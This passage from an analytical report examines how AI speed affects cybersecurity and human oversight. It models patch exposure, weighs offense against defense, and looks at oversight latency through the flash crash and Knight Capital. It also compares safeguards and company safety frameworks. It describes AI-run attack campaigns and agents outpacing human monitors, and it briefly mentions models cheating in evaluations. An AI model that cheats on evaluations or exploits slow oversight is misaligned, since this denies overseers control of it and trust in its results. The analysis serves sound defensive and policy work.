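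Even keeping a flaw perfectly secret wouldn't help if attackers can run the same search that found it. The researchers who audited PHP used models from two large AI companies, and someone else with a comparable model could have found the flaws without hearing a rumour about them. A software maker who receives a report of a flaw found by AI should probably assume that others are close to finding it too.

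### How much of the change is due to AI?

Most of the fall in Mandiant's average came too early for AI agents to have caused it. The average fell by 70 days between 2018 and 2025, from 63 to −7, and 58 days of that fall had occurred by 2023. The best public model that spring, GPT-4, had a 50% time horizon of 3.5 minutes. Kutscher (2026) writes in *M-Trends 2026* that Mandiant doesn't see AI as the direct cause of breaches even in 2025, and attributes the vast majority of intrusions to "fundamental human and systemic failures".

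Attackers had also found other ways to save time. Many criminal groups specialise in breaking in and then pass their access to a second group, which steals data or deploys ransomware. Kutscher reports that the median time between break-in and hand-over fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. It fell because the first group now often installs the second group's software during the break-in, which leaves little to hand over, and not because anyone works 1,300 times as fast.

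Changes in reporting could also shorten the measured times. If analysts notice the first attack on day three instead of day thirty, the measured time to exploit falls by 27 days even though the attackers did nothing differently. Nobody can separate this effect from real acceleration using the published data. The number of flaws has grown too. Moody's counts nearly 48,000 new ones in 2025, and Microsoft expected about 72,000 in 2026. With more flaws to choose from, attackers can start with the ones that are easiest to exploit.

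The evidence for AI's role is stronger in 2026. Microsoft's summary dates the first documented automated ransomware extortion to early July, and the PaperCut campaign followed within two months. AI agents are well suited to comparing a patch with the old code and testing an exploit until it works, and the four hours in the PaperCut timeline show that they can do this with a model from outside the leading US companies. But Microsoft also reports that AI-run attacks remain few and that people still direct most complex intrusions. A few fast attackers can shorten the time to the first attack on many flaws, so even a low volume of attacks could have a large effect on these averages.

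AI probably explains little of the shortening up to 2025 and a growing part of it since. Existing series measure that part poorly, because an average that is already negative depends more on how zero-days become known than on how fast anyone writes exploits. A better series would include only flaws that nobody had attacked before the patch, track each for the same period, perhaps 90 days, and give the share exploited by the end of each day. Recent flaws would then have had as much time to be exploited as older ones, and a sudden rise in the share attacked on the first day would be hard to explain without faster exploit-writing.

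## Does greater speed favour attackers or defenders?

Attackers often have an exploit within days of a patch, while most organisations take weeks or months to install it. The effect of faster exploits depends on both times. For one system and one flaw,

exposure = time the fix is installed − time an exploit is ready

or zero if the fix comes first. Exposure is the part of the patch window in which an attacker has a working exploit.

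Suppose attackers used to need five days after a patch's publication to write an exploit, and agents cut this to four hours.

| Time to install the patch | Exposure with a five-day exploit | Exposure with a four-hour exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 87 days | 82 days | 86.8 days |
| 21 days | 16 days | 20.8 days |
| 6 days | 1 day | 5.8 days |
| 3 days | none | 2.8 days |
| 4 hours | none | none |

Faster exploits remove the protection that prompt patching gave, but change little for the slowest organisations. An organisation that patches in three days used to finish before attackers had an exploit, and now attackers have almost three days to break in. For an organisation that patches in 87 days, the median in Moody's scans, exposure rises by only 6%.

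In this example, attackers have little to gain from writing exploits faster, because even an instant exploit would add at most four hours of exposure. Defenders could still cut exposure by weeks if they worked faster. The exception is a flaw that attackers find before a patch exists. Exposure then starts before anyone can install a fix, so it helps if defenders find the flaw first.

### Finding and fixing flaws first

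Suppose a software maker finds a flaw on day 0, writes a patch in 20 days, tests it for 10 and publishes it on day 30. A typical user installs it 60 days later. An attacker who found the flaw independently has an exploit on day 25. Publishing the patch reveals the flaw's location to other attackers, who then need four hours to exploit it.

| Change | Patch published | First exploit ready | Patch installed | Exposure |
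|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | day 30 | day 25 | day 90 | 65 days |
| Agents write the fix within an hour | day 10 | 4 hours after the patch | day 70 | 59.8 days |
| Agents also cut testing to one day | day 1 | 4 hours after the patch | day 61 | 59.8 days |
| Only installation is faster, at 12 days | day 30 | day 25 | day 42 | 17 days |

Writing the fix 20 days sooner cuts exposure by only about five days. Once the maker publishes before the independent attacker is ready, saving more time on writing or testing doesn't reduce exposure, because attackers can work from the patch. Defenders do better with a web service that runs only on its maker's own computers, since the maker can install the fix before telling anyone.

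Agents can already write some fixes quickly. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Seven automated systems spent about 143 hours looking for flaws that the organisers had planted in real open-source programs, and tried to fix them without human help. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). In the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%.

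The teams submitted patches in 45 minutes on average. DARPA didn't state in its announcement when timing started, and the average leaves out the 20 flaws that nobody fixed. A patch submitted immediately also earned twice as many points as one submitted at the deadline.

DARPA's cost of about $152 per task covers any successful task, according to its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. A task could be a patch, a demonstration that a flaw exists, or a verdict on someone else's bug report, so $152 is not the cost of a patch specifically. The teams spent $359,000 on computing and AI models, about $8,300 for each planted flaw they fixed. A single system might do the job for less, because that total includes the cost of finding the flaws and covers seven teams searching the same code.

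A fast patch may also be wrong. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, analysed the final and found that 84% of the winning team's patches were correct, compared with less than a third for each of two other teams. They also gave Claude Code, a general coding agent, the planted flaws and an input that triggered each one. Its patches passed every automatic check for 53 flaws, but human reviewers found that the patches for 20 of these flaws were wrong. Some stopped the crash without removing its cause, and one introduced a memory leak. An organisation that installs such a patch may wrongly believe it is no longer exposed.

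Reviewing the patches from Claude Code and a second agent took two person-weeks. At 40 hours a week, that is about 44 minutes per flaw for each agent, nearly as long as the systems in the final took to submit a patch. The final was easier than ordinary maintenance in some ways, because the organisers supplied tools for building and testing each program. Even so, the systems that came second and third stopped working partway through.

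*Evaluating Agentic Cybersecurity in Attack/Defense CTFs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment with 23 matches of 15 minutes between two teams of agents. Each team had one agent defending its own machine while another attacked the opponent's identical one. The defenders patched at least one flaw in 54% of cases, while the attackers broke in 28% of the time. But the defenders patched a flaw and kept the service running throughout in only 24% of cases, which shows how often a quick repair breaks something. They did both and also kept the attackers out in only 15%. The defenders had administrator access from the start, so the results don't show that agents are inherently better at defence.

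Finding flaws faster can also overwhelm the people who repair them. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports that Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and disclosed an estimated 530 serious flaws to their maintainers. By 22 May 2026, the maintainers had patched 75 of them, or 14%. That share will probably rise, since some reports may have been only days old. Still, several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't design fixes quickly enough.

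### Why installing a fix takes longer than writing it

Installing a patch may require restarting a machine in use and may stop other programs from working. Lohn and Jackson (2022) note in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* that some systems can't go offline regularly, and that many organisations won't change anything without assurance that an update is stable, so someone has to test and approve the patch. Old equipment may never get a patch, for example if its maker no longer exists. A US health-research official quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws* said that healthcare organisations take 491 days on average to patch software. If that is right, cutting exploit time from five days to four hours lengthens their exposure by 1%.

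Lohn and Jackson modelled these delays using data from earlier studies. In 78% of cases, a patch existed before the flaw became public. For the rest, their fitted curve gives a median wait of about ten days. Installation took much longer, with about half of systems still unpatched after 100 days. They modelled the share still unpatched t days after the patch comes out as e^(−t/144).

For flaws disclosed before a patch was ready, they calculated that the share of systems open to a working exploit peaks at 41% after 55 days. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, a one-page summary from their research centre, CSET, reports that if exploits and patches both took no time to write, 30% more systems would be exposed on day 100 than without either speed-up. The formula puts the exposed share at about 50%. If organisations also installed patches five times as fast, the share would be only 3%.

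The underlying data are old, and exploits now appear faster, so the case of instant exploits has become more relevant. In that case, installation speed matters most. An agent that tests an update against a company's own programs, or finds a forgotten server that still needs it, may therefore reduce exposure more than one that writes the patch.

Faster exploits also make it more expensive to test patches before installing them. Suppose three days of testing cut the chance that a patch causes an outage from 5% to 1%, and an outage costs $500,000. Testing then saves $20,000 on average. Suppose also that each day unpatched after attackers have a working exploit carries a 0.1% chance of a break-in costing $5 million, or $5,000 a day on average. If attackers need five days to build the exploit, testing finishes first and the delay adds no break-in risk. If they need four hours, the delay costs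 about $14,000 on average. Testing is still worthwhile, but if the daily risk doubled, installing the patch immediately would be cheaper, even with more outages.

Several outages in November 2026 drew attention to this risk, but officials have linked only one of them to security patching. On 17 November, an internal network that the US National Security Agency uses for classified communication went down. The agency blamed "scheduled routine maintenance", according to *DNI responds after government's classified internal network went down* (Toropin and Tucker, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems had failed to restart after patching that followed the PHP alert in October.

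Matishak (2026) reports in *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* that the disruption lasted three days. The agency closed its headquarters to most employees on the first evening and staggered their arrival times, Matishak (2026) reports in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*. The NSA said its most important capabilities kept working. The outage shows that a security patch can disrupt even an organisation with a great deal of expertise. It is weaker evidence about the effects of haste, because it came 27 days after PHP's developers released the fixes, and neither Clayton nor the agency said anyone had skipped tests.

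The companies gave other explanations, collected in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026). JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing over the summer, and said that AI agents were not the cause. It didn't state the purpose of the fix, which may have had nothing to do with security. But the defect had gone unnoticed for months, so installing a fix slowly doesn't guarantee that someone will catch its faults.

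### What happens when both sides search harder?

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, argued that growing investment on both sides favours attackers at first and defenders later. In their model, a program has N flaws, and attackers and defenders find them at random. A flaw is useful to attackers only if the defenders haven't found it. If each side searches hard enough to find x flaws, the attackers find x and the defenders already know a share x/N of those, which leaves

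S = x × (1 − x/N)

If attackers and defenders each find ten of 100 flaws, attackers have, on average, nine that defenders have missed. If each side finds 50, attackers have 25, and if each finds all 100, they have none. Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that nobody adds new flaws and that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. They found that defenders do better if both sides tend to find the same flaws, as they might when using similar AI tools.

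The model also treats a flaw as harmless once a defender finds it, which leaves out the time needed to write and install a fix. To account for this delay, let f be the share of the defenders' discoveries that they fix on every system before attackers can use them. The number of flaws useful to attackers becomes x × (1 − f × x/N).

| Flaws each side finds, out of 100 | Useful to attackers if defenders fix all they find | If they fix half in time | If they fix 14% in time |
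|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| 50 | 25 | 37.5 | 46.5 |
| 90 | 9 | 49.5 | 78.7 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 | 86 |

More searching by both sides always helps attackers unless defenders fix in time more than half of the flaws they find. The 14% in the last column is the share of flaws reported by Anthropic that maintainers had patched by May. As an estimate of the share fixed in time, it may be too low because many reports were recent, or too high because the patches still had to reach users. The later phase that favours defenders therefore depends on repairing flaws and installing patches faster, as well as searching faster.

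The answer also depends on the supply of flaws running out, which may take a long time. Lohn and Jackson looked at bug bounty programmes, in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws. The number of new discoveries per week fell over time, but so slowly that their formula gives roughly 100 in the first year and another 300 over the next nine. More recently, according to RUSI's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*, an earlier Claude Opus model found 22 security flaws in the Firefox browser, and a preview version of Claude Mythos later helped find 271. The earlier search had evidently missed many flaws that a stronger model could find.

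Lohn and Jackson distinguish a search that is only faster from one that is more creative and keeps finding new kinds of flaw. Before a program is released, speed helps defenders because they can remove flaws while no users are exposed. After release, a creative search can keep finding flaws for years, and users have to patch them. Lohn and Jackson conclude that better flaw discovery could help attackers more than defenders. The exposure model supports this conclusion more strongly for software that users are slow to update than for software that updates itself.

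### More attacks and more layers of defence

Recent arguments for an attacker's advantage are mostly about cost. The security company Irregular argues in *Offense at Scale* that most organisations used to face little serious pressure because skilled attackers were scarce. It says AI makes attacks cheaper, and that an attacker can pick the weakest point while the defender has to protect everything. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) similarly predicts far more attacks once AI can replace skilled attackers.

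More attacks raise the chance of a break-in on each day a system is exposed, but they don't lengthen the exposure. The table compares the effects of daily risk and length of exposure, assuming the daily risk stays constant throughout the exposure.

| Exploit time and daily risk | Chance of a break-in if patched in 87 days | If patched in 3 days |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days, 0.1% a day | 7.9% | none |
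| 4 hours, 0.1% a day | 8.3% | 0.3% |
| 4 hours, 1% a day | 58% | 2.8% |

Faster exploits barely matter to an organisation that is slow to patch, such as a hospital that takes more than a year, but ten times as many attacks would be a disaster. The main danger to such an organisation is therefore the attackers' throughput, not their time-to-solution. It may have been safe until now mainly because few capable attackers had time to attack it.

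An exposed system may still have other protection. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2026) models defences as layers, such as passwords, firewalls and monitoring. If each layer fails 43% of the time, the chance that at least one of five independent attempts gets through ten layers is about 0.1%. Keeping the risk that low against five million attempts would take about 27 layers.

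Lohn also modelled layers of defence that only delay an attacker until someone notices. The chance of getting through n layers unnoticed is e^(−λτn), where λ is the rate at which defenders detect attackers and τ is the time an attacker needs per layer. With λτ = 1 and ten layers, about one attempt in 22,000 succeeds. If both sides become ten times as fast, λτ stays the same. Attackers can make more attempts in the same time, but about three extra layers offset this. If only the attackers become ten times as fast, λτ falls to 0.1 and the chance of success per attempt rises to 37%. The defenders would then need 100 layers to restore the original odds per attempt.

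Layers can therefore compensate for large speed-ups on both sides but not for a large speed advantage on one. The calculation also assumes that attackers must beat each layer separately, whereas a stolen administrator password might open several at once. Unlike attackers, however, defenders can slow things down on purpose. Lohn's examples are requiring human approval for risky actions, limiting how fast data can leave the network and locking accounts.

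The arguments for a defender's advantage depend on agents sharing their findings and repairing systems directly. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* points out that when one defensive AI discovers a flaw, all users of the software can quickly benefit. In the exposure model, users benefit only once the fix is running on their machines or they have blocked access to the flaw in some other way.

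Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues (2026), in *Rising From the Ashes*, describe a more ambitious possibility, in which an agent repairs a program during an attack. This could stop the attack even if no patch existed. But they warn that a repair that keeps a program running can be worse than a crash, for example if it lets the attacker past an authorisation check. The agent would also have no time to run the tests that make organisations willing to install an ordinary patch.

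Several researchers argue that no single answer holds for all of cybersecurity. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) examined nine arguments for each side and concluded that AI would help attackers in some respects and defenders in others. An article from Harvard's Belfer Center argues that the balance is meaningful only for specific operations between specific adversaries. The exposure model supports this view, since the same faster exploit adds 1% to a typical hospital's exposure, endangers a previously safe company that patches in three days, and does not affect a service that installs its own fix before announcing the flaw.

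## Can people oversee systems that act faster than they do?

People can stop a system that acts faster than they do, but usually not before it has done some harm. The amount of harm depends partly on the oversight latency, which is the time it takes someone to notice that something is wrong, understand what is happening, decide what to do, and stop the system or undo its actions.

Speeding up one part of the oversight process may barely reduce the total latency. Suppose a monitor raises an alert within a second, but the person on duty needs 20 minutes to work out what it means, five to reach a manager who can authorise a shutdown, and five to carry it out. The total latency is about 30 minutes, and a monitor that reacts twice as fast would save at most half a second.

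### How much harm can happen first?

Let r be the highest rate of harmful actions during the response, L the oversight latency, and N the number of targets within reach. The harm H done before anyone intervenes is then

H ≤ r × L, and never more than N

If the PaperCut attacker had kept up its peak rate of 11 organisations in 26 seconds throughout a ten-minute response, the attack would have reached about 250 systems (11 × 600/26). The actual number after ten minutes was between 11 and the 78 that GreyNoise counted for the first hour.

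Attacks seldom sustain their peak rate. An attack often starts with a queue of prepared targets, and the easiest ones fall first. Attackers can also run out of targets. At the peak rate, the PaperCut target list that Blackpoint Cyber found would have lasted about 20 minutes. The attacker's own computers can also limit the rate, and GreyNoise's timeline records performance problems on the first afternoon.

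The rate in the formula has to count harm done, not attempts. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* describes a campaign against more than 460 targets in which the AI broke into none by itself. A person compromised the three confirmed victims.

The formula also leaves out harm that continues after the system stops. If an AI agent publishes a list of passwords, switching the agent off a second later doesn't prevent strangers from using them.

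### Two failures in fast markets

Financial markets have long used programs that act faster than their supervisors. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. The crash began in the E-Mini, a contract for betting on the S&P 500 share index. The times below come from *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010), a speech by an official of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and from FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

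| Time (afternoon) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | An investor's program starts selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts |
| about 2:40 | The E-Mini begins a fall of 5% in five minutes |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's software pauses E-Mini trading for five seconds, and prices then steady |
| after 2:45 | Hundreds of individual shares and funds collapse, some to a penny or less, then recover |
| 2:51 | The selling program finishes |

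The danger was hard to notice because the offers to buy that traders could see, those near the current price, held steady for most of the afternoon. But total offers to buy at all prices fell from about 100,000 contracts in the morning to 15,000 by 2:40, and to about 1,000 a few minutes later.

Understanding what was happening was even harder, because prices moved so fast that trading firms couldn't tell a real crash from an error in their data. Many firms stopped trading to be safe. This was sensible for each firm, but together they removed the buyers the market needed. Shares in Procter & Gamble were down 23% at one point and 36% a minute later, then rose by more than 25% in the next five minutes.

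The exchange's pause worked without anyone having to understand the crash. SEC staff later needed three months just to assemble the data on individual shares. But the pause covered only the E-Mini, so it didn't prevent the collapse in shares. It also didn't stop the program that was still selling.

Knight Capital, a US trading firm, had no such automatic stop on 1 August 2012, when it lost more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to a technician who installed new code on only seven of its eight servers. The eighth still held an old program that kept sending orders after it had filled the customer's request. In 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second.

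Every part of the oversight latency went wrong:

- **Noticing:** From about 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the error. The market didn't open until 9:30, but staff generally didn't read messages of this kind.
- **Understanding:** Senior staff saw unusual positions building up when the market opened. They couldn't quickly find the source, because the account mixed trades from several systems and the monitoring tool ran late in heavy trading.
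- **Deciding:** Knight had no procedures to guide staff in a serious incident, and stayed connected to the market while they looked for the cause.
- **Stopping:** In one attempted repair, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. This activated the old program on those servers too.

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account, but nothing enforced it. The firm ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, counting both shares it bought and shares it sold without owning. That averages about $2.5 million a second, so an enforced limit would have stopped trading almost immediately.

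Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), by a web operations engineer, warns against treating the SEC's order as a post-mortem, since the order was written to establish whether Knight had broken a rule. The 97 emails stand out to anyone who knows what happened next, but they may have stood out much less among that morning's other messages.

### How quickly can a driver take over?

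Research on partly automated cars measures a much simpler human response. The car drives itself until it meets a situation it can't handle, then alerts the driver to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) defines takeover time as the time from this alert to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. It cites an analysis of 520 cases in which the average was 2.72 seconds, with study averages ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At 120 km/h, a car travels about 90 metres in 2.72 seconds and 660 metres in 19.79.

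A safe design has to allow for slow drivers, not just average ones. Liang and colleagues report that a minority take far longer than the rest, and Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that collisions are outliers among takeover times. If 99% of drivers respond within the warning period, one takeover in a hundred is still too late.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, which combines 129 studies, found that drivers took back control faster when they could hear or feel the alert than when they could only see it. They were also faster in urgent situations and when they had already practised a takeover in the same experiment. Drivers who were holding a phone or doing a visual task took longer.

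*Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* argues that reaction time alone is too limited a measure of takeover quality, because a driver also needs time to stabilise the car after taking the controls. Earlier warnings can help, but Liang and colleagues found that results get worse when the warning comes unnecessarily early, and drivers may mistake a very early alert for a false alarm.

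### Where the comparison with AI agents fails

Driver takeover times probably underestimate how long people need to step in when supervising AI agents. They are measured from the car's alert, so they leave out the time it would take a person to notice the problem. The driver can also see most of the problem through the windscreen, and braking or steering will usually help. Someone supervising an agent that has changed 300 files on a dozen servers may have to reconstruct what it did before they know what to undo.

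Investigating an attack can take days. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the full extent of a largely AI-run espionage campaign after detecting it, though it banned accounts as it found them. The university's IT staff in the ARTEMIS test avoided much of this work because they knew about the test in advance.

Markets also have advantages that most companies using agents lack. Exchanges can watch a single number, the price, and can halt trading in a share for everyone. An agent may work across computers that belong to many organisations, with no shared alarm or off switch. An agent can also change its approach when something blocks it, whereas Knight's router repeated one mistake.

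The comparison with trading programs is too pessimistic in one respect, because a single agent is much slower and often needs seconds or minutes for a step. A person can follow one agent at that pace and interrupt it, but not hundreds of copies at once.

### Evaluations and legal reports take time too

Some oversight is meant to happen over days or weeks. METR says the roughly 1,000 runs in one of its time-horizon evaluations should take about a day, but the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks. Staff first set up access to the model and adapt the scaffold on a small set of tasks. They often have to restart runs because computer systems fail or a task needs fixing. Afterwards, software and people look for runs in which the model cheated, and several reviewers check the suspicious ones.

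Even a model that finished every run instantly would save METR only about one day out of seven to fourteen.

Legal deadlines for reporting incidents are similarly long. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article by The Paypers, reports that New York will require large AI developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours once its law takes effect on 1 January 2027. California already requires reports within 15 days. These deadlines don't limit the total oversight latency, because a developer has to notice an incident before reporting it.

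Reporting deadlines are too long for reports to help stop a fast incident. Knight Capital's trading error lasted 45 minutes and the mass attack on PaperCut users about 31 hours, so both would have ended before a 72-hour report was due. Reports are more useful for preventing a repeat, or for limiting harm that continues for weeks.

With a shorter deadline, companies would warn others sooner but have less time to establish the facts. A company could complete an investigation as long as Anthropic's within California's 15 days, but with a 72-hour deadline it would have to report an incident it only partly understood. Requiring a brief early report and a fuller one later would allow both an early warning and time to investigate.

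### Which remedies help when oversight is slow?

Suppose a company's agent issues 600 refunds an hour, then a fault makes every refund wrong. Staff need 30 minutes to stop the agent. The table compares five safeguards using invented figures.

| Safeguard | Wrong refunds that stand | Cost | Harm it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | none until something fails | everything before staff intervene |
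| A person approves each refund and catches 95% of errors | 15 | ten full-time reviewers, at one minute per refund | errors that look correct |
| Limit of 100 refunds an hour | 50 | work takes six times as long | one enormous refund |
| Automatic stop two minutes after the fault begins | 20 | false alarms interrupt correct work | errors that look like normal activity |
| Reversal that recovers 90% of payments | 30 | staff time to undo 300 payments | money that recipients have already moved |
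| One-hour delay before payment | 0 | every customer waits an hour | errors that take longer than an hour to find |

Advance approval suits rare decisions with large consequences. Approving each of Knight's 4 million trades, at one second per trade, would have taken a person 46 days without a break. Approving the 212 customer orders would have been easy but would not have helped, because nothing was wrong with them. According to the SEC, a second technician checking the installation could have found the missed server. That check would probably have taken minutes.

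Rate limits work even if nobody knows what is wrong, because they reduce r directly. Berman said that the selling program in the flash crash had no limits on price or time, so it sold faster than buyers could keep up. But rate limits also lower throughput when nothing is wrong, and they can't prevent a single very harmful action, such as deleting the only copy of a database. A limit also fails if it applies to each copy of an agent separately, since a thousand copies can all stay within it and still do a great deal of damage together.

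Automatic stops interfere less with ordinary work, but someone has to choose the threshold. After the flash crash, the SEC approved a trial rule that paused trading in a share if its price moved by 10% or more within five minutes. The rule paused about a dozen shares in its first few months. On its own, it would miss a steadier fall, because a share that lost 9% every five minutes could lose two thirds of its value in an hour without triggering a pause.

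Exchanges therefore use several thresholds. CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists daytime limits at falls of 7%, 13% and 20%. According to CME Group's *Understanding Price Limits and Circuit Breakers*, overnight trading in share-index futures also pauses for two minutes after a move of more than 3.5% within an hour. Longer pauses give people more time to think but delay trading for everyone else. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well in 2010 but might be too short after major news.

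An automatic stop also has to cover the right actions. Knight's limit on order prices didn't apply to orders received before the market opened, which included all 212 that caused the loss. Stopping can itself do harm. An agent halted halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable, and the trading firms' separate pauses made the flash crash worse.

People can sometimes reverse a system's actions after the event. On the evening of the flash crash, exchanges agreed to cancel trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at prices at least 60% away from the last price before that period. The SEC reported that this affected 286 securities. Sellers who traded at 50% below the earlier price got nothing back, and buyers who had bought in good faith at the cancelled prices lost their bargains. The same rule would have done little for Knight, since prices moved by more than 10% in only 37 of the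 154 stocks it traded. Some harms, such as data theft, cannot be reversed.

Deliberate delay gives people time to find a problem before it can have consequences. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research aimed at making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, had recommended 60 to 90 days. Amodei said Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time.

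The time researchers lose by waiting for a new model depends on how much better it is than the old one, which they can keep using. Suppose the new model would make their work 20% faster. In a 14-day wait, they do work that would have taken 11.7 days with the new model, so they lose about 2.3 days. In a 90-day wait, they lose 15 days. If the new model doubled their speed, they would lose 7 and 45 days. Researchers therefore lose the most time when a model speeds up research the most, which is also when there is most reason for caution.

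A fourteen-day wait is barely long enough for an evaluation that takes one to two weeks, and may leave no time to act on a bad result. It also wouldn't reveal a fault that appears only after months of use. The wait applies only to capabilities research, so it wouldn't by itself prevent harm from other uses of the model inside the company.

Anthropic also delayed the start of its next model's main training by at least six weeks. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called the delay "very substantial" and that more than 100 staff were moving to safety work. The Straits Times reports that the delay helped the company find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. But it may have little effect on the wider pace of AI. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), forecasters at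 the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

A company that waits alone also risks falling behind competitors that don't. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would include limits on how fast AI systems improve their successors. A US law could impose the same wait on every American developer, but developers abroad could continue without waiting unless their governments agreed to similar limits.

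## How should speed enter a threat model?

A faster agent makes a harm more likely only if lack of time helps prevent that harm. Researchers disagree about how often it does.

Lin and colleagues, who tested the ARTEMIS agent on a university network, argue that earlier comparisons of agents and people missed the most important added risk, which is the speed and efficiency of agents that can run in large numbers. Their best evidence is that ARTEMIS immediately started a sub-agent to investigate in the background whenever a scan turned up something interesting. By contrast, the second-best human tester noted a vulnerable server but never returned to it, although other testers reported the same flaw.

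Large numbers of agents are a greater threat if each one is cheap. The GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS cost about $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional tester, but a different version, the one that beat nine of the ten professionals, cost $59. Neither figure includes the cost of the researcher and the IT staff member who watched the agents throughout the test, though an attacker might do without them.

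The opposing view is that speed matters little if access, materials, judgment or weak defences decide the outcome. The ARTEMIS study also supports this view. The time testers spent typing did not correlate with their success, and ARTEMIS missed flaws mainly because it didn't recognise the right target. In the PaperCut campaign, the attacker sometimes took days to follow up a break-in, and in those cases breaking in a few minutes faster would have changed little. GreyNoise attributes these delays to the attacker's inaction, and concludes that basic security measures still matter against attackers with AI.

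The case for including speed in a threat model is strongest for attacks on many poorly protected targets, because an attacker can repeat a method that works with little extra effort. Against a single well-protected target, an agent that fails at one necessary stage gains nothing from being fast at the others.

### Time, cost and scale in company safety frameworks

AI companies publish safety frameworks with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) both include the pace of progress in their thresholds for AI research. OpenAI's threshold for cyberattacks doesn't include a time, and Anthropic's policy lists no threshold for cyberattacks.

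| Threshold | Time | Cost | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, cyberattacks, "High" | none | none | removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks |
| OpenAI, cyberattacks, "Critical" | none | none | can exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems |
| OpenAI, AI self-improvement, "Critical" | a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | none | none |
| Anthropic, automated AI research | AI progress at twice the earlier rate | replaces all research staff at a cost within a factor of five of theirs | none |

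The table simplifies some thresholds that can be met in more than one way. For example, a model also meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from a general instruction.

The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the High threshold for cyberattacks requires automation, so it could miss a model that makes human attackers much more effective. OpenAI's wording, "including by automating", allows for other ways of removing bottlenecks, but OpenAI doesn't specify how much faster or cheaper an attack has to become.

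OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) that its Astra model meets the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It said Astra can find unknown flaws and develop exploits for many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This description would fit a model that needed a month for each flaw as well as one that needed an hour, but the difference could be decisive for a defender.

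Time and cost affect which dangers OpenAI tracks. One condition for tracking a danger is that nobody could cause the same harm at the same scale, or for the same cost, with the tools of about 2021. Another is that the harm is felt immediately or has no feasible remedy. These conditions may soon change, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company is revising the framework.

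OpenAI's time threshold for AI research would give a late warning. The threshold would be met, for example, if a new model generation took only four weeks and that pace lasted several months. If "several" means three months, the company would produce about three generations before it could confirm that it had crossed the threshold. OpenAI calls the threshold a lagging indicator and adds an earlier one, an agent that is better at research than human scientists.

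Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of AI progress, with automation plausibly accounting for much of it. Doubling the rate of progress requires more than doubling researchers' productivity; the estimate that Kwa cites is a gain of about 3.5 times. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that the threshold refers to progress, after readers pointed out that the earlier wording could mean either progress or productivity. METR's reported finding in October of a possible doubling suggests that Anthropic could be near the threshold, although outsiders can't check the evidence.

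### Google DeepMind's method for finding costly stages

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's method for judging what a model's test results mean for real attacks. It argues that the main danger is a sharp drop in the time, money or skill needed for stages of an attack that used to require a lot of these resources. A model that becomes much better at a stage that already required few resources changes little, so evaluators first need to know which stages are resource-intensive.

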